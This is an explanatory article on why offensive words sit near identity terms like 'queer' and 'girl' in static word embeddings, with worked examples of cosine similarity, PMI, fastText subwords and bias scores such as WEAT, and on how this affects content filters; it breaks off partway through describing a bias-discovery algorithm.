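# Offensive words among the nearest neighbours of ordinary words in static embeddings, and the effect on automated content filters

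## Word vectors, nearest neighbours and text filters

A static embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called its vector, regardless of the sentence the word appears in. A training program computes the vectors from a large body of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Software for search, translation and comment moderation has used such tables since the early 2010s. In many popular tables, slurs and obscenities have vectors close to those of ordinary words, especially words for groups of people, and this can affect filters that use the tables to catch abuse.

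The nearest neighbours of "queer" depend heavily on the text used to train the embedding. Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks*, looked up the five words closest to it in five published embeddings. Their slides, *Comparative Study on Word Embeddings and Social NLP Tasks*, give the size of each training text in tokens (roughly, words). Hyphens mask letters in the offensive entries.

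| Embedding | Training text | Tokens | Five nearest neighbours of "queer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | Google News | 100 billion | genderqueer, LGBTQ, gay, LGBT, lesbian |
| GloVe-Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 6 billion | transgender, lesbian, lgbt, lgbtq, bisexual |
| GloVe-Twitter | Twitter messages | 27 billion | f-g, f-ggot, feminist, gay, c-nt |
| Urban Dictionary | a slang dictionary written by its users | 200 million | f-g, h-mo, homosexual, b-mblaster, b-ttyman |
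| Chan | the message boards 4chan and 8chan | 30 million | f-ggot, metrosexual, f-g, transvestite, h-mo |

The news and Wikipedia tables return words that people use to describe themselves. The other three return mostly insults, although the Twitter list also includes "gay" and "feminist".

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text, because Elsafoury and colleagues deliberately chose embeddings that people already use, and these differ in training method as well as in text. The best pair to compare is GloVe-Wikipedia and GloVe-Twitter, which share a method, and the contrast between them is as sharp as any in the table. The exact order of the five words deserves less weight. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, warn that training twice on the same text can give different vectors because the procedure starts from random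 numbers, and they recommend averaging over several runs. "Queer" is also an unusual test word, since it began as a slur and its targets have largely reclaimed it. Some of its offensive neighbours may reflect the older use.

*Thesis Distillation* (2023) reports a link between swear words and ordinary words for groups of people in all 15 static embeddings tested, and a significantly stronger link for marginalised groups.

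### How a program learns the vectors

Word vectors are based on an idea from 1950s linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" appears in similar sentences. Jurafsky and Martin use this example to introduce methods that calculate similarity in meaning from the contexts in which words occur.

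Word2vec, in its best-known version (skip-gram), turns the idea into a guessing game. The program starts by giving every word a random vector, usually of somewhere between 50 and 1,000 numbers. It then slides a small window along the text. In the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", the word "jam" is a real neighbour of "apricot", so the program nudges the two vectors together; it also draws a few random words, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and nudges those away. Formally, it tries to make the following quantity small:

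L = −[ log σ(c₊ · w) + Σ log σ(−c₋ · w) ]

Here w is the vector of the target word, c₊ is the vector of a real neighbour, and each c₋ is the vector of a random word. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the result can serve as a probability. After many millions of small adjustments, the program drops the prediction task and keeps the vectors.

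GloVe reaches a similar result by another road. It counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole text, then fits vectors to those counts. FastText extends word2vec by cutting words into subword n-grams, short runs of letters that have vectors of their own. With runs of three letters and markers for the word's edges, "where" becomes <wh, whe, her, ere and re>, plus the whole word, and its vector is the sum of the pieces. A misspelling that never occurred in the training text therefore still gets a vector. (The same software also trains text classifiers.)

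These methods give "wrote" and "said" similar vectors because they occur among the same other words, whether or not the two appear side by side. A slur and the polite name for the same people can also fill the same slot in a sentence, and nothing in the formula above marks one of them as an insult.

### Measuring closeness

The usual score for how alike two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

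cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

where |v|, the length of v, is the square root of v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ². The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Take three invented vectors of three numbers each:

- an identity term: (1, 2, 2), length 3
- a slur for the same group: (2, 3, 6), length 7
- "teapot": (6, 2, −3), length 7

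For the identity term and the slur, the top of the fraction is 1×2 + 2×3 + 2×6 = 20 and the bottom is 3×7 = 21, so the score is about 0.95. For the identity term and "teapot", the top is 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, and the score is about 0.19. The slur's vector is more than twice as long as the identity term's, but the division removes the effect of length. Without it, common words would tend to look similar to every other word, because their vectors tend to be longer.

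A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. To find them, a program computes this similarity for every other word in the vocabulary and takes the five or ten words with the highest scores. Each score is a single number, so it cannot distinguish a synonym from a word on the same topic, or a respectful name from a hateful one.

A context-reading model, such as BERT or a large language model, computes a word's vector from the sentence around it each time the word appears, so "queer" in the name of a film festival and "queer" shouted at a stranger get different vectors. A static embedding has one vector for both, which blends the word's uses in the training text and gives more weight to the more common ones.

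### Slurs, profanity, identity terms and reclaimed slurs

"Offensive word" covers several things that a filter ought to treat differently. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) defines slurs as words that denigrate people purely for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. Profanity means swear words and obscenities, whether or not they target anyone, so a person who swears at a broken printer is using profanity but not a slur. A sentence can also demean a group without containing any rude words. Elsafoury and colleagues give the example "women belong to the kitchen".

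Identity terms are non-offensive words for groups of people, such as "gay", "woman" and "Mexican". Researchers who measure bias usually start from a hand-made list of them. Elsafoury's *Darkness can not drive out darkness* lists "lesbian", "transgender", "daughter", "african", "arab" and others for marginalised groups, and uses words such as "man", "husband", "white" and "swedish" for comparison. The list also includes "queer", which many older speakers would consider offensive.

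A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish pride reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to the group, from insular reclamation, which expresses camaraderie between insiders. They asked members of the targeted communities to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Agreement was poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Only 21 people completed the task, and they were probably well educated, since they were recruited through networks for AI researchers. Even so, if the people such a post concerns cannot agree on its label, it is hard to see what the correct label would be.

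Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran the same posts through eight systems built on language models, which take context into account, and compared the output with the annotators' majority view. Agreement still ranged only from slightly below chance to weak (−0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance).

### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed word. It uses no vectors when it runs, but someone may have used them to build the list, by taking a few known slurs (a seed list) and adding their nearest neighbours. The table for "queer" does not quite show that a list built this way would include "queer". Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but a slur can be among the five nearest neighbours of "queer" without "queer" being among the slur's five nearest, because the slur may have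 dozens of spelling variants that lie closer to it.

A filter can use a similarity threshold instead of a fixed list. It computes the cosine similarity between each word of a text and a set of known offensive words, and flags any word above a cut-off. This catches new coinages and disguised spellings, provided they have vectors, but it can also flag identity terms directly. With a cut-off of 0.7, the filter would treat the invented identity term above, which has a similarity of 0.95, as a slur.

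A trained classifier learns from thousands of comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, adjusting its internal weights until its output matches the labels. If it receives each word as a vector from a static embedding, it can handle words that no labelled comment contained, because it treats a new word much like its neighbours. This is the main reason for using pretrained vectors, but it could also lead the classifier to treat an ordinary word as abusive because its neighbours are offensive. Classifiers that score how abusive a text is are called toxicity classifiers. The best known, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. It will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and platforms are moving to language models that receive a written policy in their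 instructions.

### Two kinds of error

A filter produces a false positive when it flags harmless text and a false negative when it misses abusive text. Most classifiers return a score, and the website's operator chooses the score at which a comment is removed or sent to a human moderator. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 and found that they balanced these errors very differently. On ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written statements in which the hate is mostly implicit, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones.

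A false negative leaves the target of abuse unprotected, while a false positive silences the writer of a harmless text. The target and the writer often belong to the same group, because the harmless texts most at risk are those that mention a minority, answer an attack on it or use its own slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, reports that HateBERT, a context-reading model for detecting abuse, scored 31.16% of the dataset's examples as toxic, although the annotators had judged all of them harmless. A classifier associated with Dolma, a large collection of training text for language models, scored 7.81% as toxic. Using a classifier like this to filter training data does not take down any posts, but it leaves future models with less of the group's own writing to learn from.

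Hartmann and colleagues also took sentences that mentioned a minority, replaced only the identity term with a word for the corresponding majority, and compared the hate scores of the two versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05.

### Causes and effects

This raises two questions. The first is why the offensive neighbours are there. The training text may contain a lot of abuse, the method may exaggerate what the text contains, or the words may play the same role in a sentence. The difference between the two GloVe tables suggests that the text is the cause, but one word is too little evidence to be sure.

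The other question is whether the neighbours cause wrong filtering decisions. The "queer" table and the swap test together do not establish that they do, and Hartmann and colleagues suspect the labelled comments instead. In HateXplain, one of their datasets, 85% of the sentences that contained their neutral identity terms carried a hate label. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat "gay" as a sign of hate even if the word's vector had no offensive neighbours. Elsafoury noted that earlier work had only shown correlations between bias in embeddings and errors in the systems that use them. There is even some evidence that vectors with offensive neighbours help detection. In the comparison by Elsafoury and colleagues, embeddings trained on social media detected cyberbullying best on four of five datasets, significantly so on three, though an overall accuracy score does not show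 whose harmless comments were flagged. Separating the two explanations takes experiments that change the vectors while the labelled comments stay the same, or the other way round.

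## Why offensive words end up near ordinary words

A slur can end up near an ordinary word because people use the two in similar sentences, or because the training text contains a lot of pornography and abuse. The embedding methods can also contribute. A static embedding has only one vector for all the senses of a spelling, fastText builds its vectors from sequences of letters, and rare words get unreliable vectors. Several of these causes can affect the same word, so it is often hard to say how much each contributes.

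### Shared contexts

Both the ordinary name for a member of an ethnic group and a slur for that group fit the gap in "The ___ next door got married." People who habitually use the slur use it in sentences about neighbours, weddings, jobs and crime, where other people use the ordinary name.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) puts a number on how strongly a word goes with another word in its surroundings. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

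PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here w is a word and c is a context word that occurs within a few words of it. P(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs that consist of w and c, P(w) is the share with w as the word, and P(c) is the share with c as the context word. A PMI of 1 means that the pair occurs twice as often as expected by chance, 0 means as often as expected, and −1 means half as often.

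Here is an invented set of counts for a tiny text with 1,600 pairs:

| | "neighbours" | "married" | "filthy" | "tea" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity term | 160 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| slur | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| "teapot" | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| all other words | 190 | 300 | 320 | 310 | 1,120 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |

For the identity term and "neighbours", P(w, c) is 160/1,600 = 0.1. Chance would give 320/1,600 × 400/1,600 = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The ratio is 2, so the PMI is 1. The same calculation for the other cells turns each word into a row of four numbers:

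- identity term: (1, 0, −1, −1)
- slur: (1, −1, 0, −1)
- "teapot": (−1, −1, 0, 1)

Each row has length √3, so the cosine similarity of the identity term and the slur is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. For the identity term and "teapot" it is (−1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 3, or about −0.67.

These counts do not record the slur and the identity term occurring side by side. The two words are similar because both are common near "neighbours" and uncommon near "tea". The slur occurs a quarter as often as the identity term, but this makes no difference because PMI corrects for frequency. Hostility partly explains why the score is 0.67 and not 1, since the slur goes with "filthy" more than the identity term does. But a real corpus has tens of thousands of context words, and most of them have nothing to do with whether the speaker likes the group.

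Word2vec never builds such a table, but it arrives at much the same place. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram implicitly factorises a table of PMI values shifted by a constant. In other words, it looks for short vectors whose dot products come as close as possible to the values in the table:

w · c ≈ PMI(w, c) − log k

where k is the number of random words that the program draws for each real neighbour. (With k = 1 the shift is zero, as in the example.) In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each word would have a row of 100,000 numbers. Word2vec has to squeeze that row into a few hundred, so words with similar rows end up with similar vectors. GloVe does something close to this with the logarithms of the counts.

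*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) calls words second-order similar if they share many context words, as "Toronto" and "Melbourne" do, and first-order similar if they often occur together. A slur and the name of its target can be similar in both ways.

In a fastText embedding, "scientist" has a cosine similarity of 0.767 with "researcher", which people use almost interchangeably with it, but only 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead", according to *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*. A slur and the name of the group it targets are related in much the same way as "researcher" and "scientist" for a writer who always uses the slur in place of the name.

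Shared contexts cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Wikipedia table had no insults among the nearest neighbours of "queer". Slurs would fit the same places in an encyclopedia's sentences, but encyclopedia writers seldom use them.

### What the text contains

The largest embeddings are trained on text scraped from the web, and much of the web is pornography. Pages meant to attract people searching for pornography repeatedly use ordinary words for people among obscene ones. A program that learns from these pages gives the ordinary words a different meaning from the one they have in, say, a customer survey. Luminoso, a company that sells text-analysis software, had this problem with its own product. It considers such text heavily over-represented in the data behind word embeddings, but it gives no figure, and it was also promoting its own corrected vectors.

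Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues provide firmer evidence in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (2022). They examined two popular embeddings trained on Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web. One was a GloVe table trained on 840 billion tokens of text up to 2014, and the other was a fastText table trained on 600 billion tokens of text up to May 2017. For each word, they subtracted its average cosine similarity to eight male words from its average similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", then divided the difference by the standard deviation of all 16 similarities. They then took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words that leaned clearly towards the female side and used a clustering program to sort them into 11 groups of similar vectors.

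Two of the 11 female groups consisted largely of sexual profanity and pornographic vocabulary. One held capitalised words and the other lower-case words, probably because capitalised words are common in page titles and lower-case words in the body of a page. "Girl", "girls", "teen", "teens", "Mom", "movies", "pics" and "webcam" fell into these two groups, and so did "Asian". Other female groups covered beauty, cooking, health and first names. The 1,000 male words also formed 11 groups, including sport, engineering, religion and war, but none was obscene.

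The groups are only rough evidence of which words are close neighbours. A clustering program has to assign every word to a group, so the group containing "girl" does not prove that the word's five nearest neighbours are obscene. The two lists of 1,000 are also not quite comparable. Among the 10,000 most frequent GloVe words, only 1,229 had at least a medium-sized female lean, while 2,686 had an equally strong male one, so the female list has to include rarer words to reach 1,000. Obscenity was also far from typical of words with a female lean. Across some 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness, a female lean went with slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.07 in GloVe and 0.14 in fastText).

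Caliskan and colleagues reported these groups only for GloVe. For fastText, they reported how many words leaned male or female and the words' parts of speech, and the results were broadly similar but milder. Of the 1,000 most frequent words, 65% leaned male in fastText, compared with 77% in GloVe. It is an open question whether "girl" is also near pornographic terms in fastText, but this seems likely because fastText was also trained on text from the web.

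The gender associations found in Wikipedia biographies, by contrast, are biased but not obscene. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) reports the words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) for each gender. For women, they concern the arts, family roles ("her husband", "her mother") and gender itself ("first woman", "feminist"). For men, they mostly concern sport, especially football. The comparison is loose because these are associations in the text itself, not between word vectors.

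Slang dictionaries can have a similar effect to pornography. An entry for an ordinary word may consist of a rude definition and a couple of rude examples, which probably explains the insults near "queer" in the Urban Dictionary embedding. A web crawl may also include copies of such entries. They would be a tiny share of hundreds of billions of tokens, but they could account for most occurrences of a rare slang word.

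*Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (Ferrer, van Nuenen et al., 2021) holds the training method fixed, unlike the comparisons above. The researchers trained a separate word2vec model on the comments of each of several Reddit communities, using the same settings. Two of the communities, r/TheRedPill and r/dating_advice, discuss dating. The first is a misogynist forum for men with 2.8 million comments, and the second has 1.4 million comments and a rule against sexist remarks. The researchers ranked adjectives by their cosine similarity to the average vector of several female words minus their similarity to the average vector of several male words, then sorted the top adjectives into topics.

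In r/TheRedPill, the most common topic among adjectives more closely associated with women was anatomy, followed by sexual relationships. For men, these topics ranked 25th and 30th. The adjectives closest to women included a crude word for sexually attractive, while those closest to men included "visionary" and "legendary". In r/dating_advice, the sexual topics were not prominent for women, and unflattering words such as "pathetic", "narcissistic" and "abusive" were more closely associated with men. The program and general subject were the same for both forums, so a different set of writers was enough to change which gender had insults near it.

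In the other communities, some of the contamination is hostile but not obscene. In r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the adjectives that leaned most towards Hispanic surnames rather than white ones included "undocumented" and "illegal". In r/atheism, the adjectives that leaned towards Islam rather than Christianity included "terroristic" and "uncivilized".

However, some of these associations simply reflect the topic of discussion. For example, "casual" was among the adjectives closest to women in r/TheRedPill because its members talk about casual sex. Ferrer and colleagues also ranked adjectives on Reddit, so the lists provide little evidence about slurs, which are mostly nouns. Even so, the study is better evidence for the role of the text than a comparison of published embeddings.

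### Several senses, one vector

"Cracker" can mean a biscuit or be a slur for white people, and both uses contribute to its single vector. Caliskan and colleagues note the same problem with "Apple", and nobody can separate the senses without the original text.

Suppose, as a reasonable simplification, that the vector for "cracker" is the average of a biscuit vector, (1, 0), and a slur vector, (0, 1), weighted by how often each sense occurs. If 80% of the uses are about biscuits, the shared vector is (0.8, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the biscuit vector and 0.24 with the slur vector. If the uses split evenly, both similarities are 0.71. Other snacks and other racial slurs would then be equally close neighbours of "cracker", even though the two groups have nothing in common.

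Dinu, Iordache and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Exploration of Pejorative Language in Social Media*, studied how often this ambiguity occurs. They collected 2,903 English words that Wiktionary lists as derogatory. Those that also appear in WordNet, a database of word senses, average about three senses. Linguists then labelled uses of such words in tweets as pejorative or not. In a sample of 944 uses of 23 words, 49.7% were pejorative, as were 51.4% in a smaller sample of 313 uses of 11 words. The share is probably lower in everyday writing, because the tweets came from a hate speech dataset.

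The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is far higher than any agreement in the studies of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues. It is evidently easier to tell whether a word means a biscuit or an insult than to tell whether an insult is friendly. A classifier using BERT vectors correctly identified 82.5% of the uses in the smaller sample, against 67.3% for always guessing a word's more common use. The surrounding words therefore contain much of the information that separates the senses, and a static embedding discards it by giving each word a single vector.

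"Queer" is a harder case because training text that spans several decades, or several kinds of website, mixes the old insult with the newer self-description. The balance depends on which pages the crawl included.

### Shared letters

Of the three methods, only fastText lets a word's spelling affect its vector. In practice it uses runs of three to six characters, counting the edge markers, as Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues explain in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016). That gives the word "cock" ten pieces:

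- three characters: <co, coc, ock, ck>
- four characters: <coc, cock, ock>
- five characters: <cock, cock>
- six characters: <cock>, which is also the whole word

Six of the ten pieces of "cock" (<co, coc, ock, <coc, cock and <cock) also occur in "cockpit". The other four don't, because they contain the end-of-word marker. "Cockpit" is longer and has 23 pieces, including the whole word.

How much similarity does this produce by itself? If every piece had a vector of the same length, and the vectors of different pieces were all at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two words would be the number of shared pieces divided by the square root of the product of the totals:

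6 / √(10 × 23) ≈ 0.40

That score comes from spelling alone and is about twice the real score for "scientist" and "smart". Training changes the score because "cockpit" occurs near "pilot" and "aircraft", and the program adjusts all of the word's pieces to fit, including the 17 that "cockpit" does not share with "cock".

The result also depends on the formula used to build the word vectors. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) gives a formula that adds only the average of the letter pieces to a word's own full vector. Under the same assumptions, the similarity of "cock" and "cockpit" falls to about 0.03. To tell whether shared letters caused an odd neighbour in a fastText table, one therefore needs to know which formula produced the table.

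Results from Bojanowski and colleagues, who did not test offensive words, show that letters are a much better guide to grammar than to meaning. They compared fastText with plain skip-gram on word analogies. On English questions about grammar, such as word endings, fastText scored 74.9% against skip-gram's 70.1%. On questions about meaning, fastText scored slightly lower than skip-gram in English (77.8% against 78.5%), and the gap was larger in German (62.3% against 66.5%).

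Letters matter most for rare words. In one hand-picked example, the closest words to "english-born" in plain skip-gram included "most-capped" and "ex-scotland", which seem to come from sports reports. In fastText they were "british-born" and "polish-born", which are clearly better. When a word never occurred in the training text, fastText has only its letters to work from. This helps with misspelt insults, but not with an unusual surname that happens to contain an obscene string, because the model has seen no uses of the surname that would move its vector away from obscene words.

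Word lists that match prefixes can also confuse unrelated words that share letters. *First Women, Second Sex* had to remove "Virginia" by hand because it matched a prefix in a list of sexual words, and "Lynch" because it matched one in a list about death. In fastText, shared letter sequences can make two words' vectors more similar without producing an outright match, which may make the error harder to notice.

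### Rare words and crowded neighbourhoods

A word that occurs a million times in the training text gets a vector based on a million contexts. If a word occurs only 20 times, and three of those are in pornographic spam, the spam will visibly affect its vector. Many slurs are rare, and so are many names for small ethnic groups.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the noise as error in how the vectors reproduce the association between two words. This error averages zero, but it varies more the less often the two words occur together. A single surprising neighbour of a rare word is therefore weak evidence unless it reappears after retraining.

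Word frequency can also shift vectors in a consistent direction, which averaging over several runs will not fix. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that in published GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words lean male on average and the rarer ones lean female, with medium to large effects. Differences in meaning alone are unlikely to follow frequency so closely.

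*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) suggests that the embedding method itself can distort word associations. It compared versions of a text in which "he" occurred more or less often while the frequency of "she" stayed almost constant. As "he" became more frequent, the measured gender association of common words moved in one direction and that of rare words moved in the other. This happened whether people regard the words as male, female or neutral, and it could reverse the words' ranking by gender association.

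This casts some doubt on part of what Caliskan and colleagues found. In their GloVe table, the share of words that lean male falls from 93% of the 100 most frequent to 55% of the 100,000 most frequent, which is the pattern a frequency effect would produce. The pornographic groups are harder to dismiss, because frequency might explain why more rare words lean female but does not explain why so many of them are obscene.

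In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few vectors, often called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many words, including words that have little to do with them. If an obscenity is a hub, it will appear in neighbour lists across the vocabulary, so its presence in the list for "lesbian" would be weak evidence of a specific link between the two words. A simple way to check for this is to count how many other lists the obscenity appears in.

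### Does training exaggerate the text?

Even if the associations come from the text, the vectors might make them stronger. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this for gender, using word2vec and Wikipedia. They took pairs such as "man" and "woman", and measured how far the vector of a third word w points along the line between them:

g(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

where x and y are the vectors of "man" and "woman". If word2vec reproduced the PMI table perfectly, this number would depend on how much more often w occurs near "man" than near "woman", after a correction for how closely the two are related. The researchers could therefore calculate the value that the text implies and compare it with the value in the actual vectors. They averaged over ten pairs. In their results, positive numbers are male and negative ones female:

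| | Implied by the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| "housekeeper" | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| "queen" | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| "king" | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| "doctor" | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| "ballpark" | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 164 words with a gender by definition (average size) | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words (average size) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 neutral words (average size) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

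Neutral words did not change on average, although individual words moved in both directions. Words that already had a gender, by definition or by stereotype, became about twice as gendered on average, though some, such as "doctor", became less gendered. The column for the text relies on two constants that the researchers had to estimate, but the averages for both gendered groups are far outside what chance would produce.

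Ethayarajh and colleagues offer second-order similarity as the explanation. "Queen" occurs near "woman" only occasionally, but the two words share many context words. Word2vec compresses the PMI table into a few hundred numbers per word, so it cannot reproduce every cell exactly, and words with similar rows end up closer together than their direct association would predict. This makes embeddings useful because they generalise beyond the word pairs that occur in the training text, but it also exaggerates the stereotype.

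The same effect should apply to slurs. A slur refers to a group by definition, as "queen" refers to a woman, and it shares contexts with the group's ordinary name. This is an inference, because the experiment covered only gender. The experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with slurs, by comparing the PMI of a slur and a group name in a known text with the dot product of their vectors.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked which documents an association comes from. Retraining the embedding without each document in turn is infeasible for more than a million newspaper articles, so they approximated the effect of removing a document. GloVe fits one set of vectors for words and another for contexts. If the context vectors stay fixed, each word vector depends only on that word's own co-occurrence counts. A program can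 then estimate how one word's vector would move if a document's counts were removed, without recomputing the vectors for other words.

They applied this to the association of science with men and the arts with women in 20 years of *New York Times* articles. To check the estimates, they deleted whole sets of articles and retrained. The actual changes almost exactly matched the predicted ones (r² of at least 0.985, where 1 is a perfect match). Deleting random articles hardly ever made a difference. Deleting the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association, less than 1% of the total, reduced it from 1.35 to 0.11 in a word2vec embedding, where 0 means no association. The program had chosen those articles by their effect on GloVe, so the result is not specific to one embedding method.

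Most of the influential articles are unsurprising. Articles such as obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men, strengthened the association, while one about barriers to women in astronomy weakened it. However, some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words that the measure uses, only synonyms for them. For slurs, this suggests that deleting every page that contains a given slur would not necessarily remove its associations, since pages with related insults also help determine the other words' positions.

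The concentration in so few articles is partly an effect of the measure, which averages over short lists of words. A handful of documents can move a rare word on such a list a long way. "Hers" and "astronomy" were the rarest words in their lists, and a large share of the most influential articles contained one or the other. Word frequency explained most of the variation in how far the words in the measure moved (r² = 0.83). As few as 0.07% of the articles were enough to reverse the association in GloVe. Slurs are rare in most edited text, so their positions may depend on similarly few pages.

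## Measuring the association between groups and offensive words

The quickest way to look for offensive associations is to print a word's nearest neighbours and read them, as in the table for "queer". This can show that a problem exists but not how large it is, because the analyst chooses which words to look up. Someone who suspects a problem will try "lesbian" and "girl" before "Norwegian" and "uncle". The analyst also chooses the length of the list, and a list of ten omits a slur in eleventh place. Finding two obscenities near "girl" is also hard to interpret without checking "boy" for comparison.

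Researchers have therefore devised scores that compare whole sets of words. Most of these scores still depend on the analyst's choice of seed lists, but other people can inspect and replace the lists.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people link words from different categories. WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. To find out whether an embedding links women with swearing more than it links men, X could hold words for women, Y words for men, A swear words and B pleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

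s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B)

The effect size d then compares the two target lists:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose s is 0.30 for "woman", 0.20 for "wife", 0.10 for "man" and 0.00 for "husband". The average is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second, and the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.11, so d is about 1.79. The 1.35 that Brunet and colleagues reported for science and men in the *New York Times* is the same kind of effect size.

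A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the difference. A program pools the target words, repeatedly splits them into two new groups of equal size, and counts how often the new groups differ more than the original ones. With seven words in each group, there are 3,432 possible splits.

The effect size d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how close either list is to swear words. If all four scores in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.79. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that d always lies between −2 and 2 in any embedding, but can be zero even when individual words have strong associations. If "girl" and "boy" both score 0.30 and "wife" and "husband" both score −0.10, the two lists have the same average and d is zero, but a filter might still mishandle "girl"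 and "boy". The score s for a single word avoids this problem, but its largest possible value depends on how far apart A and B lie in a particular embedding, so scores from different embeddings cannot safely be compared.

A positive d may have nothing to do with swear words, because it could come from men's words being closer to the pleasant ones. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

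### Relative negative sentiment bias

WEAT compares two groups at a time, which is awkward for nationality or religion. Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, proposed a score for any number of groups, relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB). They take a published list of positive and negative words, look up their vectors in the embedding, and train a simple classifier (logistic regression) to estimate the probability that a word is negative. They then apply the classifier to identity terms, which it has not seen in training. Dividing each term's probability by the sum for all the terms gives shares p₁ to pₜ that add up to 1, where t is the number of terms. RNSB is the distance between these shares and a perfectly even split:

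RNSB = p₁ log(t × p₁) + p₂ log(t × p₂) + … + pₜ log(t × pₜ)

If three nationalities get probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and RNSB is about 0.15 with natural logarithms. RNSB is zero when the shares are equal.

Sweeney and Najafian's scores for national-origin words were 0.62 in GloVe, 0.19 in word2vec and 0.01 in ConceptNet, an embedding that combines several sources. For religion words, the scores were 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03, respectively. "Indian", "Mexican" and "Russian" followed a similar pattern in GloVe, and Sweeney and Najafian took this as a sign that a later system could treat these groups unfairly in the same way.

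RNSB is closer to a real filter than WEAT is, because it runs the vectors through a trained classifier. But it divides each group's probability of being negative by the sum across groups, which discards the overall level of negativity. If the classifier gave every nationality a 90% probability of being negative, RNSB would be zero, the same score as for a perfectly fair embedding. Negative words are also not necessarily offensive, so a country could get a bad score because the news often mentions it alongside war or poverty.

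### Finding associations without a prepared list

WEAT and RNSB can only reveal associations that somebody thought to test. An American researcher might never think of looking for caste prejudice against Indian surnames, for example. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, wrote an algorithm that needs no list of suspected biases, only an embedding and a list of names. It works as follows:

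1. Take first names from US birth records and remove those with another common meaning, such as "May" and "Virginia".
2. Sort the names into 12 groups of similar vectors with a clustering program. Nobody tells the program about race or gender, but the groups largely follow race, gender and age.
3. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 categories in the same way. These turn out to be topics such as food, jobs and crime.
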